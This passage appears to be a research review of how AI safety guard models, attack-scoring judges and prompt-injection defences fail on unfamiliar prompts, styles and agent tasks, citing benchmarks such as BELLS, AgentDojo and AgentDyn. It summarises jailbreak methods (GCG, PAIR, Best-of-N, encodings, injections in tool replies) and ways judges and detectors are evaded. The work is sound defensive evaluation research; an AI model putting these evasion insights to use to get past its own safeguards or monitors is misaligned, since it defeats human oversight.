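The accuracies and gaps are Young's. The last two columns are calculated from his other results and given as ranges because he doesn't say how the guards did on the ten harmless prompts in the new set. His counts by source don't quite add up, so the ranges assume 500 harmless public prompts, the number that fits his totals. The tenth guard, a community version of LlamaGuard that was right on 38.0% of all prompts, doesn't appear in his comparison.

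### What the drop consists of

Part of the drop occurs because only 7% of the new prompts are harmless, compared with about 38% of the public ones. A guard that rarely flags anything gets nearly all harmless prompts right, so its accuracy falls on the new set even if it catches the same share of attacks. This explains all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point gap, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, but it doesn't explain the gap for Qwen3Guard-8B, whose detection rate fell by 54 to 62 points.

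The guards with small gaps at the top of the table performed less well than those gaps suggest. LlamaGuard-3-1B was right on 57.6% of all harmful prompts and 64.1% of harmless ones, not far above guessing. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B let only 12.5% of harmful prompts through but correctly flagged only 49.9%, so it must have given no usable label for over a third of them. In 11.1% of cases it answered the request as a chatbot would, and some of those answers contained the harmful material it should have blocked. Young suggests that these two guards may be better choices where new attacks are likely. They caught more of the new attacks than Qwen3Guard-8B, but they also mishandled about 35% of harmless prompts, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard-8B.

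In the decomposition used for ImageNet, Young measured S (91.0% for Qwen3Guard-8B) and S′ (33.8%) but not D, the score on fresh prompts of the old kind. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) provides a rough substitute for D. It tested 24 systems on 1,100 openly harmful requests and 300 harmless ones. In a strict mode that counts its label "controversial" as harmful, Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9% of the harmful requests and raised no false alarms. About 420 of the harmful requests came from existing public datasets. Even if all its misses were among the other 680, which people or a language model wrote for the benchmark, it caught more than 91% of those.

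Memorised test prompts are therefore unlikely to explain much of the drop. More of it probably comes from D − D′, the effect of the change of task, which here includes both harder prompts and disputed labels. In one of Young's examples of the new prompts, the user asks which security measures protect against social engineering. In another, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks about access to a database. A guard could reasonably let either through. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but Alibaba's developers might have labelled some of them differently. A human or untuned baseline on both sets would help separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, but Young doesn't give one. He acknowledges that his prompts may favour attacks he expected to work, and that the results can't prove contamination.

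Sampling error is too small to matter much for Qwen3Guard-8B, since Young puts the margin for the new set at 8.2 points either way.

He also ran five of the guards with seven instruction templates, and suggests that a guard with stable accuracy across templates may generalise better. Qwen3Guard-8B is a counterexample, because its accuracy varied by only 1.0 point across templates, yet it had the largest gap on new prompts.

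### Familiar jailbreaks and plain questions

Some safety tools miss openly harmful requests as well as disguised ones like Young's. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) found this in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, using a new version of BELLS that varies a request's harmfulness and wording separately. They collected 330 harmless, 330 borderline and 330 harmful prompts, with the harmful ones spread evenly over 11 categories. They then made more than 5,000 jailbreak versions by wrapping the request in a story or role, transforming its text, or having another model rewrite it repeatedly.

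| System | Jailbreaks caught | Plain harmful requests caught | Plain harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| LangKit | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| NeMo | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4, asked whether the prompt is harmful | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |

(The summary table in the paper appears to have the headings of the two detection columns swapped. The order here matches its results by category of harm.)

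Four of the five specialised tools caught jailbreaks more often than plain requests. The exception, NeMo, works by asking GPT-3.5, a general model, a detailed question. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are built to detect jailbreaks, so missing a plain request isn't a failure at that task. Mariaccia and colleagues included them because a company that buys one filter may expect it to stop misuse in general.

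Detection was uneven even among jailbreaks. LLM Guard did well on elaborate role-playing prompts but caught none of the requests in simple text encodings. This gap is hard to see in the average score because stories and roles make up 70% of its weight and text transformations only 19%, so a tool could miss every transformed request and still score 81%.

Most of these tools also flagged anything in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, according to the team's blog post about the study, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*. This resembles the dataset shortcuts that Fomin found in probes, although Mariaccia and colleagues didn't examine the tools' training data.

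BELLS has disputed labels too. GPT-4 caught every harmful request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only 30% of those in the "expert advice" category, where no system reached 50%. GPT-4 also helped label the prompts, which may have favoured it slightly.

In later tests by Waibl and colleagues, the best guards matched the best general models on plain harmful requests and were faster. But specialised jailbreak detectors had a median false positive rate of 50.4% on harmless requests written in jailbreak form, compared with 14.2% for general models. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of these harmless requests. Some operators would not count those flags as errors, because they would want to block any jailbreak attempt. When prompts were disguised using one visual method, 17 of 19 systems caught less than half of them.

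Waibl and colleagues also ran into a problem with machine-written test prompts. A small Mistral model scored about 97% in their first run, which was suspicious because another Mistral model had written some of the prompts. After they paraphrased those prompts, its score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed.

### New threats in live traffic

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed a commercial guard model through six rounds of retraining between April and June 2026. The guard belongs to Sangfor, a Chinese security company that employs two of the authors. In each round, staff confirmed a threat that the guard was missing and collected at least 30 examples. Language models then wrote about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts based on those examples. The system kept every prompt that the current guard got wrong or was unsure about,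 plus a sample of the rest, and trained a new version on the data kept from all rounds so far.

The table gives the guard's F1 on each threat. Version 0 is the guard before any of these rounds.

| Threat, in order of training | Version 0 | Just before training on it | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.68 | 72.68 | 96.65 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.56 | 24.62 | 98.98 |
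| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 60.96 | 70.00 | 99.21 |
| Help with gambling | 52.42 | 59.97 | 98.61 |
| Role-playing jailbreaks | 84.13 | 87.33 | 98.44 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 57.95 | 68.67 | 97.00 |

Training the guard on one threat did little to improve its scores on others. By version 5, it had been trained on five new threats, but its score on the sixth had risen by only 10.7 points. One round of training on the sixth threat raised that score by another 28 points.

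The scores after training measure how well the guard handles a threat it has just trained on, so they don't predict how it will handle the next one. Memorisation alone doesn't explain them, since the test prompts came mostly from real traffic and were kept out of the training data. The guard also did well on jailbreaks that the team reproduced from published attacks, with an F1 of 92.36 for those in mathematical notation. Ming and colleagues appear to use these same test scores to decide whether a version is good enough to release, so the guard may be partly tuned to the test through selection, but that could hardly account for a rise from 24.62 to 98.98.

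On six general safety benchmarks, the guard's scores changed by at most about three points between version 0 and version 6, so someone who looked only at those benchmarks would have missed both the weaknesses and the repairs.

The low starting scores don't show how well a guard handles an average new threat, because the team chose threats that had got past this guard and that other guards struggle with. The scores also depend on the labels. LlamaGuard-3-8B had an F1 of 0.88 on misinformation about territorial sovereignty, but Meta may never have intended it to enforce a rule against such misinformation.

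### Why the novelty detector stayed silent

Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, a guard that updates itself when a detector flags an incoming prompt as unlike its earlier data. AdaptiveGuard scored 18.80 on territorial misinformation. The detector detects the strangeness typical of jailbreaks, but these texts were ordinary prose with a new kind of harmful content. It flagged none of them, so AdaptiveGuard never trained on the category. The same happened with misinformation about physical harm. For the other four threats, the detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the prompts.

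Sangfor's system has a different novelty score, based on meaning:

s(x) = (1/k) · Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)))

Here φ turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and cos measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. The sum runs over the k = 10 training texts x′ closest to the new text x. A calmly worded paragraph on an unfamiliar topic can therefore get a high score. The system keeps texts that score above the 99th percentile of the training data, groups similar ones, and sends a group to staff once it has 30 texts.

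The comparison doesn't show that this score would have found the new categories unaided. Ming and colleagues say that such gaps are found mainly through customers and that staff confirm every threat before retraining starts, whereas AdaptiveGuard had to notice the threats by itself. With this human confirmation, Sangfor's system dealt with 14 of 15 threats in two months. It failed twice on an attack that uses languages with little training data, because the models that generate its training prompts are weak in those languages.

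Attacks can also change gradually. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own labels, with no human labelling after the first month, reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

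Retraining a detector on its own labels works when each week's jailbreaks resemble earlier ones closely enough for it to label most of them correctly. If it labels an entirely new attack as harmless, retraining reinforces the mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second monitor that separates the jailbreak in a suspicious prompt from the request, attaches the jailbreak to questions already known to be harmful, and checks whether a language model now answers them. At a 1% false positive rate, this monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it found some machine-generated attacks that the retrained detector missed.

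The slow drift in this study may be partly due to its data. The study covers only reusable jailbreaks written by people, and assumes that attackers don't adapt to the detector. The team also simulated many of the dates by drawing each day's jailbreaks from a public website according to their popularity there.

### Agent logs, conversations and written policies

A guard can also fail on a familiar harm in an unfamiliar format. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on ATBench's recorded agent runs and on two benchmarks that give the guard a written policy along with the case. The table gives F1 scores.

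| Guard | Built for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | Prompts and replies | 7.30 | 59.53 | 13.19 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | Prompts and replies | 8.28 | 8.02 | 70.41 |
| AgentDoG-4B | Agent runs | 71.10 | 60.64 | 65.92 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | Written policies | 7.05 | 87.59 | 72.00 |
| DynaGuard-4B | Written policies | 60.47 | 59.25 | 75.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | General use | 66.52 | 81.79 | 76.90 |
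| UniGuard-0.6B | Several formats | 66.40 | 64.78 | 74.93 |

AgentDoG, PolicyGuard and DynaGuard each scored highest on the benchmark that shares developers with it. The lowest scores, F1s of 7 or 8, mean that a guard missed nearly all the unsafe cases or that nearly all its flags were wrong. Scores in the sixties are harder to judge, because a guard that flags everything gets an F1 of 67 on a test set that is half unsafe, and the main results don't include false positive rates.

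Pham and colleagues trained UniGuard on 1,000 public safety cases, rewriting each as a multi-turn chat, an agent log and a log of several agents working together. They rewarded the model for representing versions of the same case similarly. UniGuard's F1 averaged 45 points higher than the starting model's, and it lost at most about one point on ordinary prompts and replies. Without the reward for similar representations, the average F1 fell by 20.5 points. UniGuard had seen synthetic agent logs in training, so the logs in ATBench were new to it in style but not in format.

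Pham and colleagues report no detection scores for multi-turn chats, only a plot of the models' internal representations. In the original model, safe and unsafe cases were fairly well separated for single prompts and replies but mixed together for chats and agent logs. Young tested only single messages, as did Waibl and colleagues, so there is little evidence on how guards handle harm that develops over a conversation.

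### Guards that reason before they answer

A guard would plausibly generalise better if it reasoned about the policy before giving a label. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (*Safety Through Reasoning*, 2025) tested this at NVIDIA by training the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same safety data with and without written reasoning. On standard benchmarks, reasoning raised average F1 only from 83.2 to 84.1. On two benchmarks with custom policies, which can contradict the rules a guard learned in training, it raised the average from 84.5 to 87.8.

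Nearly all of that gain came from one of the two benchmarks, CoSA, where F1 rose from 81.8 to 88.2. On the other, it rose by half a point. CoSA's policies fit particular settings, such as a game that allows slurs. Cutting the reasoning to a single sentence preserved the result on standard benchmarks but lost most of the gain on custom policies.

A baseline version of Llama, trained to reason but not to moderate content, scored 68.4 on the standard benchmarks and 83.6 on the custom policies, where it nearly matched the guard trained without reasoning. Safety training therefore helped mostly on the standard rules, and a model that could reason needed much less of it to apply a new policy.

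A written policy can define what counts as safe and unsafe, which removes one cause of the gaps on new prompts, but it doesn't help much if the guard can't interpret the material. PolicyGuard-4B, which reads policies and had the highest score on PolicyGuardBench, did worse on ATBench's agent logs than any other guard in the comparison.

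## Judges that score safety tests, applied to outputs they were not validated on

Some guard models that companies use as live filters, such as LlamaGuard-3 and WildGuard, also serve as judges in safety tests, where they decide whether a tested model's replies were harmful. A judge's mistakes change the safety score, and someone who sees only the score can't tell whether a difference comes from those mistakes or from a change in the tested model.

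### How a judge produces a score

*When Scanners Lie* (2026) describes the procedure that automated attack-testing tools such as Garak and PyRIT share. Each tool sends attack prompts to a model and records the replies. A judge labels each attack a success or failure, and the tool combines the labels into an attack success rate.

Developers validate a judge by comparing its labels with people's labels on a fixed set of replies. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) did this with 596 replies from the set used to validate HarmBench's judge. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models, prompted to act as judges, caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies. A model that gave these replies could therefore look dangerous or nearly harmless, depending on the judge.

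A judge can miss harmful replies or wrongly flag harmless ones, and both errors affect the score:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Suppose a model gives harmful replies 20% of the time on both an old task family and a new one. The judge never flags a harmless reply, but it misses 10% of the harmful replies in the old family and 34% in the new one. The measured rates are therefore 0.20 × 0.90 = 18% and 0.20 × 0.66 = 13.2%. The new family looks safer by 4.8 points, although the true rates are equal. The true rate on the new family could rise to about 27% before its measured rate reached the old family's 18%.

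False alarms, by contrast, raise the measured rate. If the judge also flagged 6% of the harmless replies in the new family, its errors would cancel out and the measured rate would be 18% for both families.

Splitting a held-out gap into the parts caused by test-set reuse, change of task and sampling error doesn't reveal this problem, because the split is calculated as if every score were correct. All 4.8 points would be attributed to the change of task.

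### The same answers in a different style

The 24-point rise in the miss rate in this example is the largest that Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) measured in *Know Thy Judge* when they changed only the writing style. They took 100 replies, half of them harmful, from a public dataset for comparing judges, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People then labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels. Their labels matched the old ones at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed what was harmful.

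The story style caused the most trouble. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the error rates, with a true harmful rate of 50% throughout.

| Judge | Harms missed, original | Harms missed, story | Harmless replies flagged, original | Harmless replies flagged, story | Measured harmful rate, original | Measured harmful rate, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% | 55% | 39% |
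| ShieldGemma-9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% | 30% | 17% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% | 55% | 47% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% | 54% | 58% |

With three of the judges, a model that told stories would look safer than one that gave the same harmful information plainly, while with LlamaGuard-3-8B it would look slightly more dangerous. The HarmBench judge's accuracy fell by only 8 points, from 83% to 75%, because it flagged fewer harmless replies as well as fewer harmful ones. Someone who checked only accuracy would miss the 16-point fall in the measured rate.

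The other styles mattered less. The news style doubled the HarmBench judge's miss rate to 24% but hardly affected the other judges, and bullet points made almost no difference.

With only 50 harmful replies, each one counts for two percentage points, so WildGuard's rise comes from five replies and could be partly chance. The HarmBench judge missed 12 more than before, which is harder to attribute to chance. The original scores may also overstate how well the other three judges perform, because their developers released them after the dataset came out and might have trained them on it or on similar data.

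Eiras and colleagues also found that adversaries who can add text to a model's replies can make some judges label every harmful reply safe.

### Replies produced by attacks

Researchers often use judges to compare attacks, which can change much more than the style of a reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a poster at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined three kinds of distribution shift that occur together in these comparisons: attacks can distort a model's output, different models write differently, and some kinds of harm are harder to recognise than others.

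The researchers took 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench and put them to four open models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They asked directly and also used four attacks:

- GCG adds a string of text to the request and adjusts it until the model is likely to start by agreeing.
- GCG-REINFORCE adjusts the added text using a judge's verdicts on the replies.
- PAIR has another language model rephrase the request repeatedly.
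- Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters in the request and tries again, up to 10,000 times.

StrongREJECT, an existing judge, screened the replies, and people then rated 6,642 of those it had flagged from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. Only 1,437 of the flagged replies, or 22%, were harmful by this standard (the paper accidentally swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). Instructions that wouldn't work still counted as harmful if the model was trying to comply, so StrongREJECT's false alarms were not just failed attempts to help with something harmful.

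The study then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful. On replies from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for the GCG-REINFORCE attack to 0.64 for GCG. Changing the threshold can't make a judge reliable when its scores barely separate harmful from harmless replies. The ROC curves for Aegis-Guard, LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench judge were also often close to chance, though replies from the larger Qwen3-32B tended to be easier to judge.

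Changing the tested model could also change which attacks were hard to judge. The HarmBench judge was right on only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to direct requests, which were among the hardest to judge for that model, but on up to 58% of such replies from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. A judge's accuracy on a new attack against one model, and on a new model under another attack, may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy when the new attack is used on the new model.

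These results cover replies that are harder to judge than most. Most attack attempts end in a plain refusal, which judges usually label correctly, but StrongREJECT had already removed nearly all of those, so accuracy on unfiltered replies would be much higher. The screening also removed any harmful replies that StrongREJECT failed to flag, so the study is much better evidence about false alarms than about missed harms. All four judges are specialised open models, one built on Llama 2 from 2023, and the newest general models might do better.

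Even rare false alarms can greatly inflate measured attack success, because testers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the replies it produces. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, independently each time, an attack that produces 1,000 harmless replies has a 63% chance of being counted as a success. In one comparison in the study, Best-of-N had the highest measured attack success rate, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

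An attack can also be tuned on a judge. GCG-REINFORCE repeatedly changes its text based on the judge's verdicts, so it may come to exploit the judge's mistakes. As the attacks were optimised, human ratings of harmfulness stayed about the same, probably in part because the screening removed most refusals from the early stages.

### Which harms and criteria judges disagree about

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges' accuracy varied between HarmBench's categories of harm. The paper suggests that subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence, but gives this as an illustration, not a measured ranking.

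*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., 2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, compared two groups of harm. One group contained 300 requests for advice in regulated fields, such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The other contained 56 requests about violence, extremism, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. GPT-4o-Mini answered all the requests in English, and Google Translate translated the requests and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu.

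Six general models then judged each answer on six yes-or-no criteria. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Each range covers the six languages.

| Criterion | Advice and decisions | Violence and similar harms |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer safe? | −0.04 to −0.01 | 0.42 to 0.61 |
| Does it refuse? | 0.05 to 0.60 | 0.89 to 0.93 |
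| Is it helpful? | 0.19 to 0.37 | 0.66 to 0.78 |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.46 to 0.65 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 to 0.67 | 0.52 to 0.65 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.10 to 0.25 | −0.04 to 0.03 |

The judges agreed on the safety of advice no more than chance would predict, even though pairs of them gave the same label 74% to 79% of the time. Most of the labels were "safe", so judges would often agree by chance. Two judges that each labelled a random 88% of answers safe would agree 79% of the time. A developer who validates a judge by raw agreement can easily overestimate its reliability when most cases have the same label.

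Part of the disagreement was about policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields, while the other judges mostly accepted it. Other disagreements look more like mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the Hindi version of one answer unsafe because it lacked a warning, but labelled the English original safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed that Gemini 2.5 Flash was generally better at detecting what an answer contained than what it left out.

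Without human labels, the study can't show which judge was right. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. GPT-4o-Mini, which was judging its own answers, gave the same safety label in every language for all the advice, but a judge that always answered "safe" would also do this.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better definition of safety in the instructions helps 13 judges. The judges could learn from new information, but they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their default assessments. This suggests that unclear policy is not the main problem.

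### Remedies and what they cost

Gao recommends that evaluators have people label a sample of replies, report the judge's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) and recall (the share of harms it catches), and correct the score. The correction is

true rate = measured rate × precision / recall

In the invented example, the judge has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.66 on the new family, so the corrected rate is 13.2% / 0.66 = 20%. Using the old family's recall of 0.90 would give 14.7%, which is still too low. Evaluators therefore need human labels for a sample from each new family, and they need to report the judge's errors separately for each family.

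Labelling takes a lot of work because people have to search the unflagged replies for harmful ones the judge missed. Of 1,000 replies in the new family, the judge would flag 132 and leave 868 unflagged, 68 of them harmful. Checking only the flagged replies would take less work but would find none of the judge's errors. To find 50 harmful replies, people would have to label about 250 chosen at random. The estimated miss rate would still have a 95% margin of about 13 points either way, and the corrected harmful rate could range from 17% to 25%.

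*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the measured attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. This takes less labelling, since only flagged replies need labels, but it can only lower a score, so it can't account for harmful replies the judge missed. Precision also depends on how common harmful replies are. A judge that catches 90% of harmful replies and flags 5% of harmless ones has a precision of 82% if 20% of replies are harmful, but only 27% if 2% are. A precision measured on one attack can therefore be badly wrong for another, even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

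Evaluators can also collect several flagged replies to each request before declaring that an attack succeeded. If 22% of flagged replies were truly harmful, each independently of the others, ten flagged replies would have a 92% chance of including at least one harmful reply. This takes more computing, and it doesn't help when the judge keeps making the same mistake on a request.

A panel of judges doesn't solve that problem, because judges share many of their errors. For some requests in the study, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on replies that all the others had misjudged. The researchers built a test set for future judges, JudgeStressTest, from 971 replies that at most one judge got right.

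It takes less work to test whether a judge changes its verdict when someone reformats or paraphrases a reply. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) provides open-source software for building such tests, and in preliminary trials no judge was consistently reliable. A judge that makes the same mistake on every version of a reply can still pass these tests.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also proposes testing models only on requests whose replies judges can score reliably. Its ReliableBench keeps 41 of the 100 HarmBench requests, which raises the judges' average accuracy from 57% to 70% (a figure caption gives the starting point as 53%). The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because the requests were chosen by the judges' accuracy on the same labelled replies used to measure it. A more serious problem is that a model could become more dangerous on the other 59 requests without any change in its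 ReliableBench score.

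## Prompt-injection defences moved from AgentDojo to AgentDyn

When an attacker hijacks an AI agent, ordinary code can usually check the result, such as an email the user never asked for, so a prompt-injection benchmark can score attacks without a judge. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known benchmark of this kind, and many developers have reported their defences' results on it. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on new kinds of task, and most either stopped the agent from doing its user's work or let many attacks through.

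### How AgentDojo tests an agent

AgentDojo simulates four settings, called suites: an office workspace with email, a calendar and shared files; a team chat on Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each suite has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are an attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every injection task in the same suite. The workspace suite has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which give 240 attack cases. The four suites together have 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, which give 629 cases.

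In each case, the agent calls tools to carry out the user's request, and one of the tools returns text that contains the attacker's instructions. When the agent has finished, a short program checks its answer and the state of the simulated accounts to determine whether it completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred programs to a language-model judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

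GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, completed 69% of user tasks when nobody attacked it. Its utility under attack, the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects, was 50%.

### Four types of defence

Prompting defences change the text the agent reads. One repeats the user's request after every tool reply. Another, called spotlighting, marks tool replies and adds an instruction not to obey commands inside the marks.

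Filtering defences put a detector between the tools and the agent. The detector is usually a prompt classifier like the ones Biswas tested in isolation. Li and colleagues used PIGuard, ProtectAI's detector and Meta's PromptGuard 2.

One type of defence trains the agent's model to resist injections. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to follow the user's request and ignore instructions in outside data.

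System-level defences limit what the agent can do, whatever it reads. Four of them were in the test:

- Tool Filter has the model choose the tools it needs from the user's request alone, and removes the rest.
- CaMeL has the model turn the request into a program before it sees any outside data. CaMeL then runs the program under strict rules about which data can reach which tool.
- Progent gives the agent permission to use certain tools and updates those permissions as it works.
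- DRIFT also starts from a plan, but a second component can approve departures from it.

Some of these defences have close ties to AgentDojo. Tool Filter first appeared in the AgentDojo paper, whose lead author also led the work on CaMeL. Li and colleagues say that benchmarks like AgentDojo strongly influence how researchers design and optimise defences. If they are right, this is tuning by selection, which is hard to measure afterwards.

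### What AgentDyn changed

AgentDyn has three suites: online shopping, software projects on GitHub, and daily life. Its tasks are longer than AgentDojo's and involve more tools.

| | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| User tasks | 97 | 60 |
| Attack cases | 629 | 560 |
| User tasks that require replanning | 6 | 60 |
| Average number of tools available | 19.9 | 33.3 |
| Average number of steps in a task | 3.5 | 7.1 |
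| Average number of applications in a task | 1.4 | 3.2 |

In most AgentDojo tasks, the agent can work out every step from the user's request. To pay a bill in a named file, it reads the file and sends the money. In AgentDyn, the bank might reply that a payment over $500 needs a one-time password, which it has just emailed to the user. The agent then has to find the password in the inbox and go back to the payment.

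The bank's reply is also an instruction from a third party, and the agent can't finish the task without following it. Every AgentDyn task contains at least one helpful instruction of this kind, in a place the agent can't avoid. AgentDojo has few such instructions, so a defence tested there can ignore or delete every instruction in a tool reply and lose little utility.

An agent in AgentDyn has to decide which outside instructions to trust, and the benchmark provides realistic clues. On web pages, the attacker's text appears only in places that a stranger could plausibly control, such as an advertising banner. AgentDojo sometimes puts the attack in the main text of a harmless person's website. Li and colleagues object that a defence then can't tell whether the owner or an attacker wrote the text.

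### Results on both benchmarks

The table shows utility under attack and attack success rates. All rows are for GPT-4o except Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model. The AgentDojo figures come from a table in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025), except Meta SecAlign's, which come from Li and colleagues. CaMeL's AgentDojo figures are its developers' own, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce them.

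| Defence | Utility, AgentDojo | Utility, AgentDyn | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 55.5% | 57.7% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the request | 67.3% | 56.1% | 27.8% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.6% | 52.2% | 41.7% | 27.6% |
| ProtectAI | 21.1% | 0.6% | 8.0% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | – | 1.5% | – | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | – | 20.8% | – | 27.2% |
| Meta SecAlign | about 80% | 53.4% | 1.9% | 9.0% |
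| Tool Filter | 56.3% | 4.9% | 6.8% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 54.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | – | 5.8% | – | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | – | 27.1% | – | 0.8% |

The prompting defences preserved utility but gave little protection. Repeating the request cut attack success by about half on AgentDojo and by less than a fifth on AgentDyn. Spotlighting cut it by a little over a quarter on both benchmarks.

ProtectAI's detector and PIGuard reduced utility almost to zero because they couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. Debenedetti and colleagues had already reported that ProtectAI's detector produced too many false positives on AgentDojo. With PromptGuard 2, GPT-4o completed 60.0% of tasks when there was no attack, so the detector seldom flagged helpful instructions. But when it detected an attack, the system discarded the whole tool reply, including information the agent needed.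 Deleting only the suspicious passage might have saved some of those tasks.

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks with any of the 12 models that Li and colleagues tried. They explain that CaMeL's program is written in advance, so it has no step for an unexpected request. Tool Filter fails for a similar reason. For example, it removes the email tool before the bank asks for the password sent by email.

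Missing tool documentation may have contributed to CaMeL's score of zero. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, points out that the model must know the format of each tool's output to write a program that processes it. AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't include these formats, so CaMeL's developers added them for their own tests. Li and colleagues used CaMeL's official code but don't mention adding the formats for AgentDyn. Better documentation might let CaMeL complete a few tasks, but it wouldn't solve the planning problem.

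Progent and DRIFT can adjust during a task, but they still lost much of their utility. Progent had trouble assigning permissions across so many tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it blocked nearly everything useful. DRIFT's results varied greatly between models. When there was no attack, GPT-5.1 completed 61.7% of tasks undefended but only 1.7% with DRIFT, while GPT-4o completed 30.0% with DRIFT. A difference that large suggests DRIFT doesn't work properly with GPT-5.1, which is a separate problem from replanning.

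### Why the undefended agent matters

CaMeL and the filters did far worse on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo, but harder tasks can't be the main reason, because undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack was near 50% on both benchmarks.

GPT-4o's utility under attack was near 50% on both benchmarks partly by coincidence. Without attacks, its utility fell from 69.0% on AgentDojo to 53.3% on AgentDyn, so the new tasks are harder for it. But attacks reduced its utility much less on AgentDyn, which roughly offset the greater difficulty.

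Without attacks, Tool Filter's utility fell by 65 points, from 73.1% on AgentDojo to 8.3% on AgentDyn. Undefended GPT-4o lost 16 points, or 30 using the higher AgentDojo score of 83.0% that Bhagwatkar and colleagues list. If harder tasks lowered both scores equally, Tool Filter itself accounts for the other 35 to 49 points of its drop.

Meta SecAlign is built on Llama 3.3 70B rather than GPT-4o, so it needs a different baseline. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports that, on AgentDojo, training raised the Llama model's utility from 59.8% to 84.5% and cut attack success from 14.7% to 1.9%. The developers note that the utility gain is specific to this Llama model. On AgentDyn, the training looks much less effective, with attack success falling only from 11.9% to 9.0%.

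But untrained Llama completed only 6.2% of AgentDyn's tasks under attack. An agent that fails this often may never reach the attacker's text, or may fail to carry out the attacker's instructions, so its 11.9% attack success rate is a poor measure of how vulnerable a working Llama agent would be. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a better comparison because it completed 55.4% of tasks under attack, about as many as Meta SecAlign. With no added defence, its attack success rate was also 11.9%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed a similar share of tasks but had higher attack success rates, at 37.8% and 20.6%.

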